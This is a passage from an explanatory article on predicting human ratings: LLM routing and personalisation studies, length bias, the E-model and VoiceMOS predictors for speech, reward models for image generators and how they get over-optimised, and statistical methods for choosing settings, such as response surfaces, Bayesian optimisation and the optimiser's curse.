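Single votes are hard to predict, and most of the improvement comes from features that everyone weighs the same way. The last row combines the gains from prompts and tastes, so the gain from tastes alone is probably smaller. But the test could not measure the full benefit of knowing a user, because the predictor had no information about who cast each vote.

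For groups of votes, the predicted probabilities were close to the actual shares, though somewhat overconfident for the most lopsided comparisons. The test votes came from the same period and the same AI models as the training votes, so they do not show how accurate the estimates would be for newer models.

### Choosing an answer for each user

Fradkin and colleagues used the fitted model to compare ways of choosing an AI model for each request (routing) with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts and simulated users by drawing their tastes at random from the estimated distributions.

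| What the system does | Predicted win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Sees all ten answers and picks the best for the average user | 54% |
| Sees all ten answers and knows the user's exact tastes | 65% |
| Sees all ten answers and has learned tastes from 40 votes | 60% |
| Chooses a model from the prompt alone, before any answer exists | 50% |
| Chooses from the prompt and 40 past votes, before any answer exists | 54% |
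| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro the user's tastes in the prompt | 68% |

Every figure in this table is a prediction from the fitted model. Nobody voted on the chosen answers.

Choosing a model from the prompt alone, before any answer exists, is much less effective. Much of the shortfall arises because the researchers' forecasts barely predicted which model would do best on a given prompt. Another reason is that the same model answers differently each time. With the prompt and model held fixed, the value of an answer to the average user had a standard deviation of 0.56 logits across attempts, about as large as the 0.54-logit advantage that one model has over another on a particular prompt.

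The 65% also comes partly from having ten answers to choose from. When the researchers replaced the ten models with ten attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a system that knew the user's exact tastes still had a predicted win rate of 61%. When the system knew only the prompt, choosing from ten Gemini attempts gave 56%, slightly better than choosing from one answer by each model. A variety of models therefore helps only when the system knows something about the user.

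The researchers steered Gemini 2.5 Pro by turning each simulated user's strongest tastes into up to four instructions, such as to keep the answer short or leave out emoji. They tested this with 100 users and 100 prompts. The steered answers suited the intended user, but judged by the average user's tastes, they would have won only 49% of votes against a new answer written without the instructions. Steering and routing combined reached 77%.

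These win rates are probably too high, because the model that selects the answers also scores them. If it overrates links, a system that uses it will choose answers with links, and the predicted win rate will be inflated. Links accounted for 42% of the gain from steering, and a link raises an answer's score whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, the predicted win rate would fall to 61% for steering and 64% for routing. The model's overconfidence about lopsided comparisons is also a concern, because a router selects answers with a large predicted advantage.

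Fradkin and colleagues varied the estimates within their margins of error and found that steering and personal routing still did better than routing by prompt. This check accounts for chance error in the estimates but not for a mistake in the form of the model. A live test with real users would account for both.

### Why the two studies disagree about personal information

Knowing the user raised the predicted win rate from 54% to 65% in the Arena study, but improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points in PRISM. Several differences in method could explain why only the Arena study found a large benefit. In both studies, people differed in how much weight they gave to length, with a standard deviation of about three quarters of the average weight.

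The most obvious difference is how much information the predictor had about people's tastes. Chen and colleagues had to estimate each PRISM participant's tastes from about six conversations. The simulated system that reached 65% was given the exact tastes. When it had to learn them from votes, ten votes provided only 29% of the additional benefit of having the exact tastes, and forty provided 58%. When it also had to choose a model before seeing any answers, its predicted win rate with ten votes was just 51%.

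Real users may also be less consistent than simulated ones, whose tastes never changed. In PRISM, the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people. The weight on similarity to the prompt varied between conversations but hardly between people. If Arena users' tastes for links and tables also depend mostly on the question, learning from their past votes would help much less than it did in the simulation.

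The two studies also measured different outcomes. Chen and colleagues counted how many pairs of replies the predictor put in the right order. Personal information can change the predicted order only when the average person would rate the two replies almost equally, and in those cases the person's actual choice is close to random. Fradkin and colleagues measured the benefit of picking the best of ten answers, which can be large for a user with unusual tastes. A small gain in accuracy is therefore compatible with a larger gain from routing, though probably not one as large as 11 points.

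Finally, tastes could matter more for Arena's answers than for PRISM's. PRISM's models had a 50-word limit, whereas Arena's answers averaged 800 tokens and some contained tables, emoji and links. The gain from steering came almost entirely from length and those three features. PRISM's regression had no separate inputs for tables, emoji or links, so it cannot confirm that tastes for them last.

For a developer with only a few ratings per user, PRISM is the better guide because it tested predictions against real people's later choices. Its results suggest improving the predictor for all users before personalising it. The Arena results are a good reason to test personalisation on users with long histories, and the simplest version to try is an instruction in the prompt.

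### Whether length is a bias

In both datasets, people rated longer answers higher, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote them. This may be because people use length as a sign of quality. PRISM participants saw longer replies as more factual and informative, although the association was weak. But longer replies can contain more facts, so the participants may have been right.

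Length still had a large effect in the Arena model after controlling for judged accuracy, so accuracy as judged does not fully explain the preference for longer answers. But the AI judge makes mistakes, and its rubric excluded helpfulness. The effect of length could therefore reflect errors that the judge missed, or useful explanation that the rubric did not reward.

Other evidence suggests that people often want the extra text. In PRISM, length affected ratings more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and such questions often need a fuller answer. Length affected ratings less among participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. At least 24% of participants asked for more detail at some point and at least 7% asked for less, although requests for more detail are unsurprising given the 50-word limit.

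People sometimes prefer shorter text. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found that users of an academic advice forum on Reddit tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, favoured longer and more formal ones. The programmers using GitHub Copilot were also less satisfied when its responses were long.

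Whether to correct for length therefore depends on what the ranking is for. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge as a stand-in for people, so if the judge favours longer answers more than people do, that is an error worth correcting. Arena's votes come from people, so the uncorrected ranking better predicts which answer they would choose. The corrected ranking is more useful to someone who plans to set the length themselves and wants to know which model has the better content. Even then, a single β for all users will be wrong for the roughly 9% who prefer shorter answers.

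A randomised experiment could separate the effect of padding from that of useful detail. One model would write three answers to each question: a short one, a longer one with the same facts, and an equally long one with more correct facts. People would then compare two of the three, chosen at random. If the padded answers beat the short ones, people are rewarding length itself. If only the answers with more facts win, the length coefficient mostly reflects content, and removing it would penalise models for being informative. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

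## Predicted opinion scores for synthetic speech and images

The regressions on Arena and PRISM data explain ratings people had already given, but engineers working on phone calls, synthetic voices and image generators often want a score for something nobody has rated yet. The E-model for telephone calls is their easiest predictor to follow, because it is a formula whose inputs an engineer can mostly set or estimate in advance.

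### From delay and lost packets to an opinion score

The E-model first combines everything that affects a call into a rating, R, from 0 to 100. In the notation of the ITU tutorial,

R = Ro − Is − Id − Ie,eff + A

- Ro is the basic signal-to-noise ratio.
- Is covers problems that occur along with the voice, such as speech that is too loud.
- Id covers delay and echo.
- Ie,eff covers compression and lost packets, the short pieces of sound that an internet call consists of.
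- A is an allowance for convenience, since people tolerate poorer sound from a phone they can use in a moving car.

The ITU's standards branch, in ITU-T's *The E-model, a computational model for use in transmission planning* (2000), then converts R into a mean opinion score:

MOS = 1 + 0.035R + R(R − 60)(100 − R) × 7 × 10⁻⁶

With every input at its default value, R is 93.2. The three terms are then 1, 3.26 and 0.15, so the predicted MOS is 4.41. The highest score the formula can give is 4.5.

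Without echo, a one-way delay of up to 100 milliseconds costs nothing. For longer delays, the formula takes X = log₂(delay/100) and subtracts

25 × [(1 + X⁶)^(1/6) − 3 × (1 + (X/3)⁶)^(1/6) + 2]

At 200 milliseconds, X is 1 and the penalty is 3.0 points of R, which hardly matters. At 400 milliseconds, X is 2 and the penalty is 24.1 points, which is enough to turn a very good call into a mediocre one.

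Packet loss entered the standard in 2002, according to ITU-T's *The E-model* (2015), the edition now in force. *Efficient Quality-Based Playout Buffer Algorithm* (2009) gives the penalty as

Ie,eff = Ie + (95 − Ie) × loss / (loss/BurstR + Bpl)

Here, loss is the percentage of packets lost, Ie is the penalty for the compression method without packet loss, and Bpl measures how well that method tolerates loss. BurstR is 1 if packets are lost at random and higher if they are lost in clumps. *Improving Conversation Quality for VoIP Through Block Erasure Coding* (David, DeSimone and colleagues, 2019) uses an Ie of 0 and a Bpl of 25.1 for G.711, a common telephone compression method, with software that conceals the gaps. With these values, a random loss of 5% lowers R by 95 × 5/30.1, or 15.8 points.

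| Connection | R | Predicted MOS | Predicted share of users rating it good or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default values | 93.2 | 4.41 | 98% |
| 200 ms delay | 90.2 | 4.34 | 97% |
| 5% packet loss | 77.4 | 3.92 | 86% |
| 400 ms delay | 69.1 | 3.56 | 72% |
| 400 ms delay and 5% packet loss | 53.4 | 2.75 | 34% |

The penalties add up on the R scale but not on the MOS scale. The long delay alone lowers the MOS by 0.85, and the packet loss alone lowers it by 0.49. Together they lower it by 1.66, more than the sum of 1.34. A linear regression of MOS on delay and loss, with no term for the combination, could not capture this extra drop.

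David and colleagues used the model to settle a trade-off of this kind without a new listening test. A sender can add spare packets that let the receiver rebuild lost ones, but the receiver then has to wait for a whole block of packets to arrive. With blocks of ten packets and three spares, the wait was 400 milliseconds and the predicted MOS was lower than with no protection. With blocks of five packets and two spares, the wait was 200 milliseconds, and the predicted MOS rose by nearly a point when the network lost 10–15% of packets.

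However, ITU-T states that the estimates are for planning and "not for actual customer opinion prediction", wording it kept in *The E-model* (2014). The formula is meant for comparing connections, and ITU-T warned in 2000 that nobody had adequately checked whether different impairments add up on the R scale. The last row of the table is therefore the least certain.

Some inputs also depend on the planner's judgment. ITU-T lets planners add up to 10 points of A for a phone in a moving vehicle. Adding all 10 to the call with a 400-millisecond delay raises its predicted MOS from 3.56 to 3.99, although the call sounds the same. The 2015 edition also lets planners choose a lower sensitivity to delay for less interactive uses, such as listening to a lecture.

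### Predictors that work from the recording

The E-model has no input for how a voice sounds, so it cannot compare two speech generators. Older measures of sound quality, such as PESQ, need a clean original to compare with the recording. This works for a phone line but not for a synthetic voice, because there are several good ways to say the same sentence.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to predict the MOS from the recording alone. They typically start with a network such as wav2vec 2.0, which has already learned to represent speech from large amounts of unrated audio. They add a layer that turns this representation into one number, then train the whole network to match the average scores from a listening test. Some teams also give the network the identity of the listener behind each rating, which serves the same purpose as the rater offsets in a mixed-effects model.

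The main public test of these predictors is an annual competition. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) describes the first one. Its main dataset had 38 recordings from each of 187 sources, nearly all speech generators or programs that convert one voice into another. Eight people rated each recording from 1 to 5 for naturalness. Teams received 70% of the recordings with their ratings for training, and 22 teams submitted predictions for others they had not seen.

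The organisers judge predictors mainly by rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical. The best results include:

| Year | What the predictors scored | What the correlation compares | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English synthetic and converted voices | Generators | 0.94 |
| 2022 | Chinese synthetic voices | Generators | 0.98 |
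| 2025 | Generated music | Generators | over 0.95 |
| 2026 | Speech after noise removal | Single recordings | 0.78 |
| 2026 | Emotional synthetic speech | Single recordings | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| 2026 | Which of two noise-removal programs did better on a recording | Pairs of recordings | 0.49 |

The 2025 figures come from *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025), and the 2026 figures come from *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Earlier challenges ranked whole generators by the average over each one's recordings. The 2026 challenge had 18 teams and ranked single recordings, which is harder, so the lower numbers in 2026 do not mean that predictors got worse.

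### Why whole systems are easier to rank than single recordings

Suppose the average listener score for a recording is made up of

generator's quality + recording's own merit + rating noise

with variances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The recording's own merit is whatever makes it better or worse than the same generator's other recordings. Suppose also that a predictor's score is the generator's quality plus a random error with a variance of 0.2. The only thing the two scores share is the generator's quality, so their correlation over single recordings is

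0.5 / √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.67

Averaging six recordings from each generator divides every other variance by six. The correlation becomes

0.5 / √(0.55 × 0.53) = 0.92

The main 2022 dataset has roughly six test recordings per source, so one might expect even a fairly crude predictor to reach a correlation above 0.9.

The predictor in this example cannot tell a generator's good recordings from its bad ones. It is still useful to a researcher who wants to know which generator is best, which is the reason *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives for ranking whole systems. But if a developer uses one generator to make ten versions of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, the choice will be random, despite the predictor's correlation of 0.92. Training a generator also relies on differences between its own recordings.

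The correlation also depends on how much the generators differ, for the same reason that reliability does. If the spread of their quality halves, its variance falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the correlation over six recordings drops from 0.92 to 0.75 with no change in the predictor. The 2024 challenge tested this situation by running new listening tests with only the best 50%, 25% or 12% of the systems from the 2022 data (*The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, 2024). Huang reports that predictions for these systems were much less accurate than for the full range. Developers of new voices nearly always face this situation, since they compare good systems with slightly better ones.

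Predicting comparisons between pairs in 2026 was harder still. Listeners heard the same original recording processed by two noise-removal programs and scored the difference from −3 to 3. Predictors were more likely to pick the version listeners preferred when the listeners heard a large difference. The task was probably harder partly because both versions share an original. A predictor can achieve a good correlation over single recordings by detecting that some originals were much noisier than others, but this doesn't help it choose between two versions of one original. The team that did best on pairs scored each recording separately and subtracted one score from the other.

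### New voices, languages and listening tests

Averaging removes only errors that differ from one recording to the next. If a predictor underrates a particular generator's voice, all of that generator's recordings will score too low, and so will their average. Adding a shared error of this kind with a variance of 0.2 to the example reduces the correlation over six recordings from 0.92 to 0.79. Even with unlimited recordings, the correlation would reach only 0.85.

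In the main dataset in 2022, no team had significantly larger errors on generators missing from its training data. Sixteen of the 21 teams did have larger errors for new listeners, and six had larger errors for the one new speaker. However, the new generators were similar to the old ones and were rated in the same listening test. In the Chinese dataset, which came from a different listening test, four teams did significantly worse on new generators.

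The Chinese results also show that a predictor can rank generators well and still get their scores wrong. Teams had only 136 rated Chinese recordings to train on, yet the best correlation was 0.98. The size of the errors, however, varied much more between teams than it did in the English data. Huang and colleagues point out that a MOS depends on the listeners, the instructions and the other recordings in the test. A voice rated 4 alongside robotic voices from 2008 may be rated 3 alongside current ones. A predicted MOS of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same predictor, not with a 4.2 from somebody else's listening test.

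The 2023 challenge was a stricter test, because the teams had to submit their predictions before anyone knew the ratings. The recordings were French synthetic speech, converted singing voices and noisy Chinese speech, and the organisers provided training data only for the Chinese speech. According to Huang, no team scored well on all three with the same predictor. Many teams did well on singing, which surprised the organisers, so it is hard to guess which kinds of unfamiliar audio predictors will handle poorly.

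In the 2025 challenge, teams trained predictors on separate listening tests for speech at sampling rates of 16, 24 and 48 kHz, then predicted the scores from a test that mixed the rates. All eight predictors, including the organisers' own, ranked natural human speech at 16 kHz lower than listeners did. Seven also overrated human speech that software had degraded and then artificially restored to 24 kHz. Recordings at 16 kHz lack the highest frequencies that recordings at 24 or 48 kHz can contain, and the predictors may have scored recordings higher simply for containing those frequencies. Because all eight ranked the 16 kHz speech too low, averaging their predictions would not have corrected the error.

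One response is to train predictors on more listening tests. *WTMOS* (2026) uses a series of tests dating back to 2008. Adding tests exposes a predictor to more voices, but it also mixes scores that are not strictly comparable, and the tests cannot include future generators.

### Training a voice on its predicted score

A generator can make thousands of recordings an hour during training, too many for people to rate, so developers use a MOS predictor's score as the reward. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does this with WaveGrad 2R, a generator that turns random noise into speech over many small steps. A predictor called UTMOS scores only the finished recording, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

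UTMOS was the best predictor in the 2022 challenge, but it was trained on that challenge's data. Most of those recordings came from competitions dating back to 2008, so they included many examples of bad synthetic speech but few that would help it distinguish between two good voices. In 2026 the organisers used it as their baseline for predicting the naturalness of emotional speech, and most teams beat it.

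A higher UTMOS score after such training is weak evidence of a better voice, because the training would raise the score whether the generator had improved or had found sounds that UTMOS overrates. A listening test can help distinguish the two. If the predicted MOS rises by 0.6 and listeners who do not know which version they are hearing raise their scores by 0.5, most of the gain is real, but if they raise their scores by only 0.1, most of it is predictor error. Predicted and measured gains can differ widely, as they did for Rieser and Lemon's spoken dialogue system.

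*Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) does not predict a MOS, arguing that existing predictors learned from too narrow a range of recordings. Its reward model compares each synthetic recording with a human recording of the same sentence by the same speaker. This avoids a problem with public voting, where people may choose a generator because they like the speaker it imitates. It also gives the generator a human target, whereas a MOS predictor may keep rewarding changes that make the voice less natural.

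The drawback is that developers need a matching human recording for every sentence they train on. The comparison also has the same problem as PESQ, because a generator could say a sentence well but score lower for saying it differently from the human speaker. This reward model includes features of rhythm and intonation, which might make that more likely if it penalises any departure from one speaker's delivery.

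### Predicting which image people will prefer

Predictors for images usually learn from people's choices between two images rather than from scores. They take a prompt and an image and return one number. The difference between two images' numbers determines the probability that people prefer the first, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the data behind two widely used predictors. HPSv2 learned from about 434,000 images, paired by prompt, with one person choosing the better image in each pair. PickScore learned from choices made on a website where people typed their own prompts and picked one of two images or declared a tie. The source of the choices affects which images the predictor scores highly. Training a generator to raise its PickScore can make it produce more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, even when the prompt does not ask for them.

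The newest predictors have far more data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one trained on about 5 million pairs of votes from Arena's image leaderboard, which covered more than 100 generators between April 2025 and June 2026. Before training, the researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts.

A developer can use such a predictor to choose a setting. Many image generators have a guidance scale, w, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the image. At each step, the generator works out what it would do with the prompt and without it, and then uses

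without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A w of 1 follows the prompt normally, and higher values exaggerate its effect. The developer can generate images for the same few hundred prompts at several values of w and choose the value with the highest average predicted score. The predictor is fairly well suited to this, because averaging cancels many of its errors. But high guidance tends to produce garish colours and less varied images. If the predictor overrates strong colours, the developer will choose too high a value, however many prompts they use.

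Training the generator on the score can make such errors much larger. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator to raise its HPSv2 score. The score rose throughout training, but at around step 160 the images began to collapse into extremely saturated colours. With a different predictor, UnifiedReward, the score also rose quickly while the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. The researchers judged the collapse by eye, which is enough for a fault this obvious but would not detect a small one.

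They blame part of the problem on how the training method, GRPO, uses the scores. It generates a group of images for each prompt and rewards each one according to

(image's score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose three images score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their rewards are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 would give the same rewards, although differences this small are probably error in the predictor. The generator then learns from the error as if it were a strong preference. HPSv2 gave more tightly bunched scores than UnifiedReward, and the images collapsed sooner with HPSv2. The proposed remedy is to compare the images in pairs instead of scoring each one alone, which keeps the rewards further apart and avoids exaggerating tiny differences. In the reported examples, the generator trained this way kept its original style. Comparing in pairs would not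 help if the predictor consistently ranked the worse image higher.

### Losing variety

Training on a predicted score can also make a generator's images too similar, even if each one looks good. The predictor scores images one at a time, so the scores don't fall when the images all look alike. The generator gets the highest average score for a prompt by producing the best-scoring image every time.

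*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this narrowing "preference mode collapse". Every predictor is biased towards some styles, and training pushes the generator towards them. In one example, the predictor gives a high score to an image that a person scores low because its style does not fit the prompt. The researchers try to offset this bias by adding words such as "Realistic" to the prompt when the predictor scores the image. This requires knowing the direction of the bias. Votes between two images for one prompt can hardly measure the loss of variety, though someone who wants four different ideas for a poster would notice it immediately.

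The project that used Arena's votes guards against several of these faults. While training the predictor, the researchers randomly altered the images' brightness, contrast and saturation so that it would depend less on them. They also combined the predictor's score with checks that the image contains what the prompt specified and nothing it excluded, because a preference score does not directly measure either. A further penalty targets tricks that they had already seen generators use, but a generator may develop others that nobody has noticed yet.

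Detecting new ways of exploiting a predictor requires a judge that played no part in the training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps some automatic evaluators out of training for this purpose. If a generator's score rises on the training predictor but not on the others, the generator has probably exploited a quirk of that predictor. If the score rises on all of them, the gain may still be false, since predictors that learned from similar votes can share a bias towards saturated colours. The study therefore also includes human comparisons, which rate visual quality separately from how accurately the image shows any requested text. But the only judge was one of the paper's authors, who knew what the experiment was meant to show. Judgements from several outsiders who did not know which method had produced each image would be much better evidence.

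## Choosing a setting with a fitted predictor

According to the straight line fitted to the warmth ratings, the best setting is the warmest one tested, where the line predicts a rating of 61 but people gave 57. More ratings would not have helped, because a straight line is always highest at one end of the range, even when people like the middle best.

### Fitting a curve

The simplest remedy is to give the regression the square of the setting as a second input. For the five warmth averages, the result is

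predicted rating = 60.43 + 4 × warmth − 6.86 × warmth²

The negative coefficient bends the curve downwards, so the predicted rating is highest where the slope is zero. The slope is 4 − 2 × 6.86 × warmth, so the predicted best setting is a warmth of 0.29, with a predicted rating of 61.0. R² rises from 0.48 for the line to 0.97 for the curve.

An R² that high is flattering, since the curve has three coefficients and only five averages to fit. A stricter check leaves out one setting at a time, fits the formula to the other four and predicts the missing one:

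| Warmth | Mean rating | Curve, fitted to all five | Curve, fitted without this setting | Line, fitted without this setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 57.5 |
| −0.5 | 56 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 54.6 |
| 0 | 60 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| 1 | 57 | 57.6 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

By this test the curve's R² is 0.46. The line's is −1.27, so its predictions are worse than guessing 57 every time. The curve does well on the three inner settings, where its errors are about 1 or 2 points, and badly at the two ends, where it has to predict beyond the settings it was fitted to. Further out, at a warmth of 2, the line predicts 65 and the curve predicts 41, and there is no way to tell from the data which is closer.

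With more ratings, the developer can locate the peak more precisely. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each setting has 400 scores, the estimated location of the peak has a standard error of about 0.07. With only 25 scores per setting, the coefficient on the squared term has a standard error of 4.3, so the developer could not rule out a straight line.

The predicted best setting also depends on the shape of the formula. Adding a cubed term moves the peak from a warmth of 0.29 to 0.39. The choice makes little difference here because the curve is flat near the top. Any warmth between 0 and 0.58 has a predicted rating within 0.6 points of the best.

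A fitted parabola can misplace the best setting because it is symmetrical, while people's ratings may not be. In See and colleagues' chit-chat experiment, the most engaging weight on rare words was 4, but a parabola fitted to the six average ratings peaks at about 0, with an R² of 0.68. Engagingness collapsed at a weight of 8, which lowers the right side of the parabola and, because of the symmetry, moves its peak to the left. The mistake would be small here, since engagingness was only 0.14 points lower at 0 than at 4, but a parabola is a poor way to choose the setting of any control that works well up to some point and then suddenly produces nonsense.

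### Several controls at once

With two controls, the best setting of one can depend on the other. Suppose that a developer gets these ratings:

| | Curt | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 60 | 66 |
| Long answers | 66 | 58 |

Starting from short, curt answers, adding warmth gains 6 points and adding length gains 6 points. A developer who tested each change separately would expect 72 from making both, and would get 58. This dependence is called an interaction, and a regression can represent it only if it includes the product of the two controls as an input:

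rating = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × length + b₃ × warmth² + b₄ × length² + b₅ × warmth × length

The squared terms are still necessary because a formula with interactions but no squares can always reach its highest prediction at a corner of the tested range, where every control is at its minimum or maximum.

The number of coefficients grows quickly, from 6 for two controls to 15 for four and 21 for five. Response surface methods, which George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced in 1951 for chemical processes, keep the number of experiments manageable. The experimenter starts with a few settings close to the current one, fits a flat surface to the results and moves in the direction where the surface rises fastest. When a flat surface no longer fits, they add settings that can reveal curvature, fit the full formula and solve for the point where every slope is zero. A common design for four controls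 needs 25 settings, whereas testing every combination of three levels per control would need 81.

A point where all the slopes are zero can be a saddle instead of a peak, meaning it is a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another. The ratings above suggest a saddle, since short, warm outputs and long, curt ones are equally good, and a compromise might be worse than either. So the experimenter has to check the curvature in every direction before adopting the solution.

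### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation also alternates between fitting and testing, but it does not assume a parabola. It usually fits a Gaussian process, a model that assumes only that similar settings get similar ratings. For every untested setting, this gives a predicted rating and a standard deviation, which is small near tested settings and large far from them. A rule then picks the next setting to try. One common rule is to choose the highest expected improvement over the best rating so far:

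expected improvement = (prediction − best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (prediction − best) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the prediction, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. Suppose the best rating so far is 61. A setting near the tested ones has a predicted rating of 62 with a standard deviation of 1, so its expected improvement is 1.08. A distant setting has a predicted rating of only 60, but its standard deviation is 5, so its expected improvement is 1.53. The method tries the distant setting because it is more likely to beat 61 by a wide margin.

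Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, with people judging every round. Half of their 360 participants tuned four settings of a program that summarises news articles: a hard limit on length, a penalty on length, the sampling temperature, and top-p, which stops the program from choosing the least likely words. The other half adjusted the colours of photographs. The first four rounds used settings spread evenly across the range. From the fifth round, the optimiser chose settings based on the participant's own judgements, until the participant was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

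The participants' ratings of the summaries rose over the rounds, and the summaries got shorter. However, none of the four measures of overlap with a human-written summary changed significantly. The study had no group that kept seeing random settings, so it cannot show how much of the rise in ratings was due to the optimiser.

The six interfaces differed in how people gave their opinions. People who scored one result at a time needed more rounds than those who compared two. With summaries, final satisfaction averaged 57 out of 100 for single scores, 64 for choices between two and 74 for rankings of several summaries with ties allowed. Ou and colleagues recommend showing several results at once and letting people indicate how far apart the results are. This is sensible when each person is tuning a system for themselves, since 20 noisy scores provide very little information about how to set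 four controls.

When choosing a default setting for all users, a developer can use a predictor in place of human raters during the search, then return to human raters at the end. Zhang, Belardi and colleagues (2026) did this with image generators in *Optimize Your Sampling*. These generators remove noise from an image over many steps, typically 50. Using five steps takes a tenth of the computation but makes the images worse. The researchers searched for the best schedule, meaning the five noise levels at which to take the steps. They scored each candidate schedule by generating 128 images and averaging their scores from HPSv2, one of the image predictors described earlier. For the generator SDXL, the search stopped improving after about 17,000 images, or roughly 130 schedules.

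They then compared the chosen schedule with the default five-step schedule on new prompts. HPSv2 scored the chosen schedule's image higher for 70.7% of the prompts. When 58 people compared SDXL images, the chosen schedule won 70.6% of the time on quality and 66.8% on how well the image matched the prompt, with ties split equally.

This close agreement contrasts with the garish images produced by a generator trained on HPSv2. A likely reason is that the search could change only five numbers, so it had far fewer ways to exploit the predictor's mistakes than training does. The default five-step images were also poor, which left a large and obvious gain to find. The test with people covered only one of the six text-to-image generators the study tuned.

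Zhang and colleagues also report that five steps with the new schedules retain 89–94% of the quality of 50 steps. These percentages are ratios of HPSv2 scores, which have no natural zero, and the default five-step schedules already retain 81–88%. The new schedules closed 25–71% of the gap in score between five default steps and 50, depending on the generator.

### What a given accuracy is worth

Whether a predictor is accurate enough depends on how much better the chosen option will be than an average one. Suppose there are n candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of σ, and the predictor's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality. If both follow a bell curve, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality that is ρ × σ × z above average. The highest of n scores is, on average, some number mₙ of standard deviations above the mean.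 Hence

expected gain = ρ × σ × mₙ

The value of mₙ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The table gives the gain in units of σ and the share of candidate pairs that each predictor would put in the right order. For jointly normal variables, that share is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Candidates | ρ = 0.3 (60% of pairs right) | ρ = 0.5 (67%) | ρ = 0.8 (80%) | Perfect predictor |
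|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 3.24 |

A predictor that gets only two pairs in three right still achieves half the gain of a perfect one. Chen and colleagues' linear regression is about this accurate on PRISM. Adding candidates makes up for a weak predictor only slowly. With a correlation of 0.5, a developer would need nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect predictor achieves with ten.

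Developers can usually measure only the predictor's correlation with noisy ratings, which is lower than its correlation with true quality. This does not bias the estimated gain if σ is also the standard deviation of the ratings, because noise lowers the correlation and raises the standard deviation by the same factor, leaving their product unchanged. For example, if ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the predictor, using the predictor to choose the best of ten settings should gain about 15 points.

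Both numbers have to describe the candidates the developer is choosing between. Ten answers by one model to one prompt differ much less than ten answers drawn from a whole dataset. The predictor may also be worse at telling them apart, as in the earlier example of recordings from a single speech generator.

### The optimiser's curse

The winning candidate will also usually turn out worse than its score, even when the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

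Settings differ in their true ratings, so choosing the one with the highest estimate normally gives a better-than-average setting. Suppose a developer compares ten settings, and the errors in the estimates vary as much as the true ratings do, both with a standard deviation of σ. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, and the highest is on average 1.54 × 1.41σ = 2.18σ above the mean. The correlation between estimates and true ratings is 1/√2, or 0.71, so by the selection formula the chosen setting's true rating is on average only 1.09σ above the mean, and the other half of the apparent gain is error.

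Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper replaced some of its simulated figures but kept the conclusion that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. The disappointment is therefore largest when developers compare versions whose true values are nearly equal.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before acting on them. In the simplest case, this means shrinking each estimate towards the overall mean, as a mixed-effects model does with raters' offsets. The adjustment multiplies each estimate's distance from the mean by the share of the estimates' variance that comes from true differences. In the example with ten settings, this share is 0.5, which reduces the predicted gain from 2.18σ to the correct 1.09σ.

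The warmth ratings show how much shrinkage depends on the number of scores per setting. The five averages have a variance of 21. With 400 scores per setting, the error variance of each average is 1, so the true variance is about 20 and the multiplier is 0.95. The top average of 62 shrinks only to 61.8. With 25 scores per setting, the error variance is 16, so the true variance is only about 5 and the same 62 shrinks to 58.2. These figures are rough because five settings are too few to estimate a variance well.

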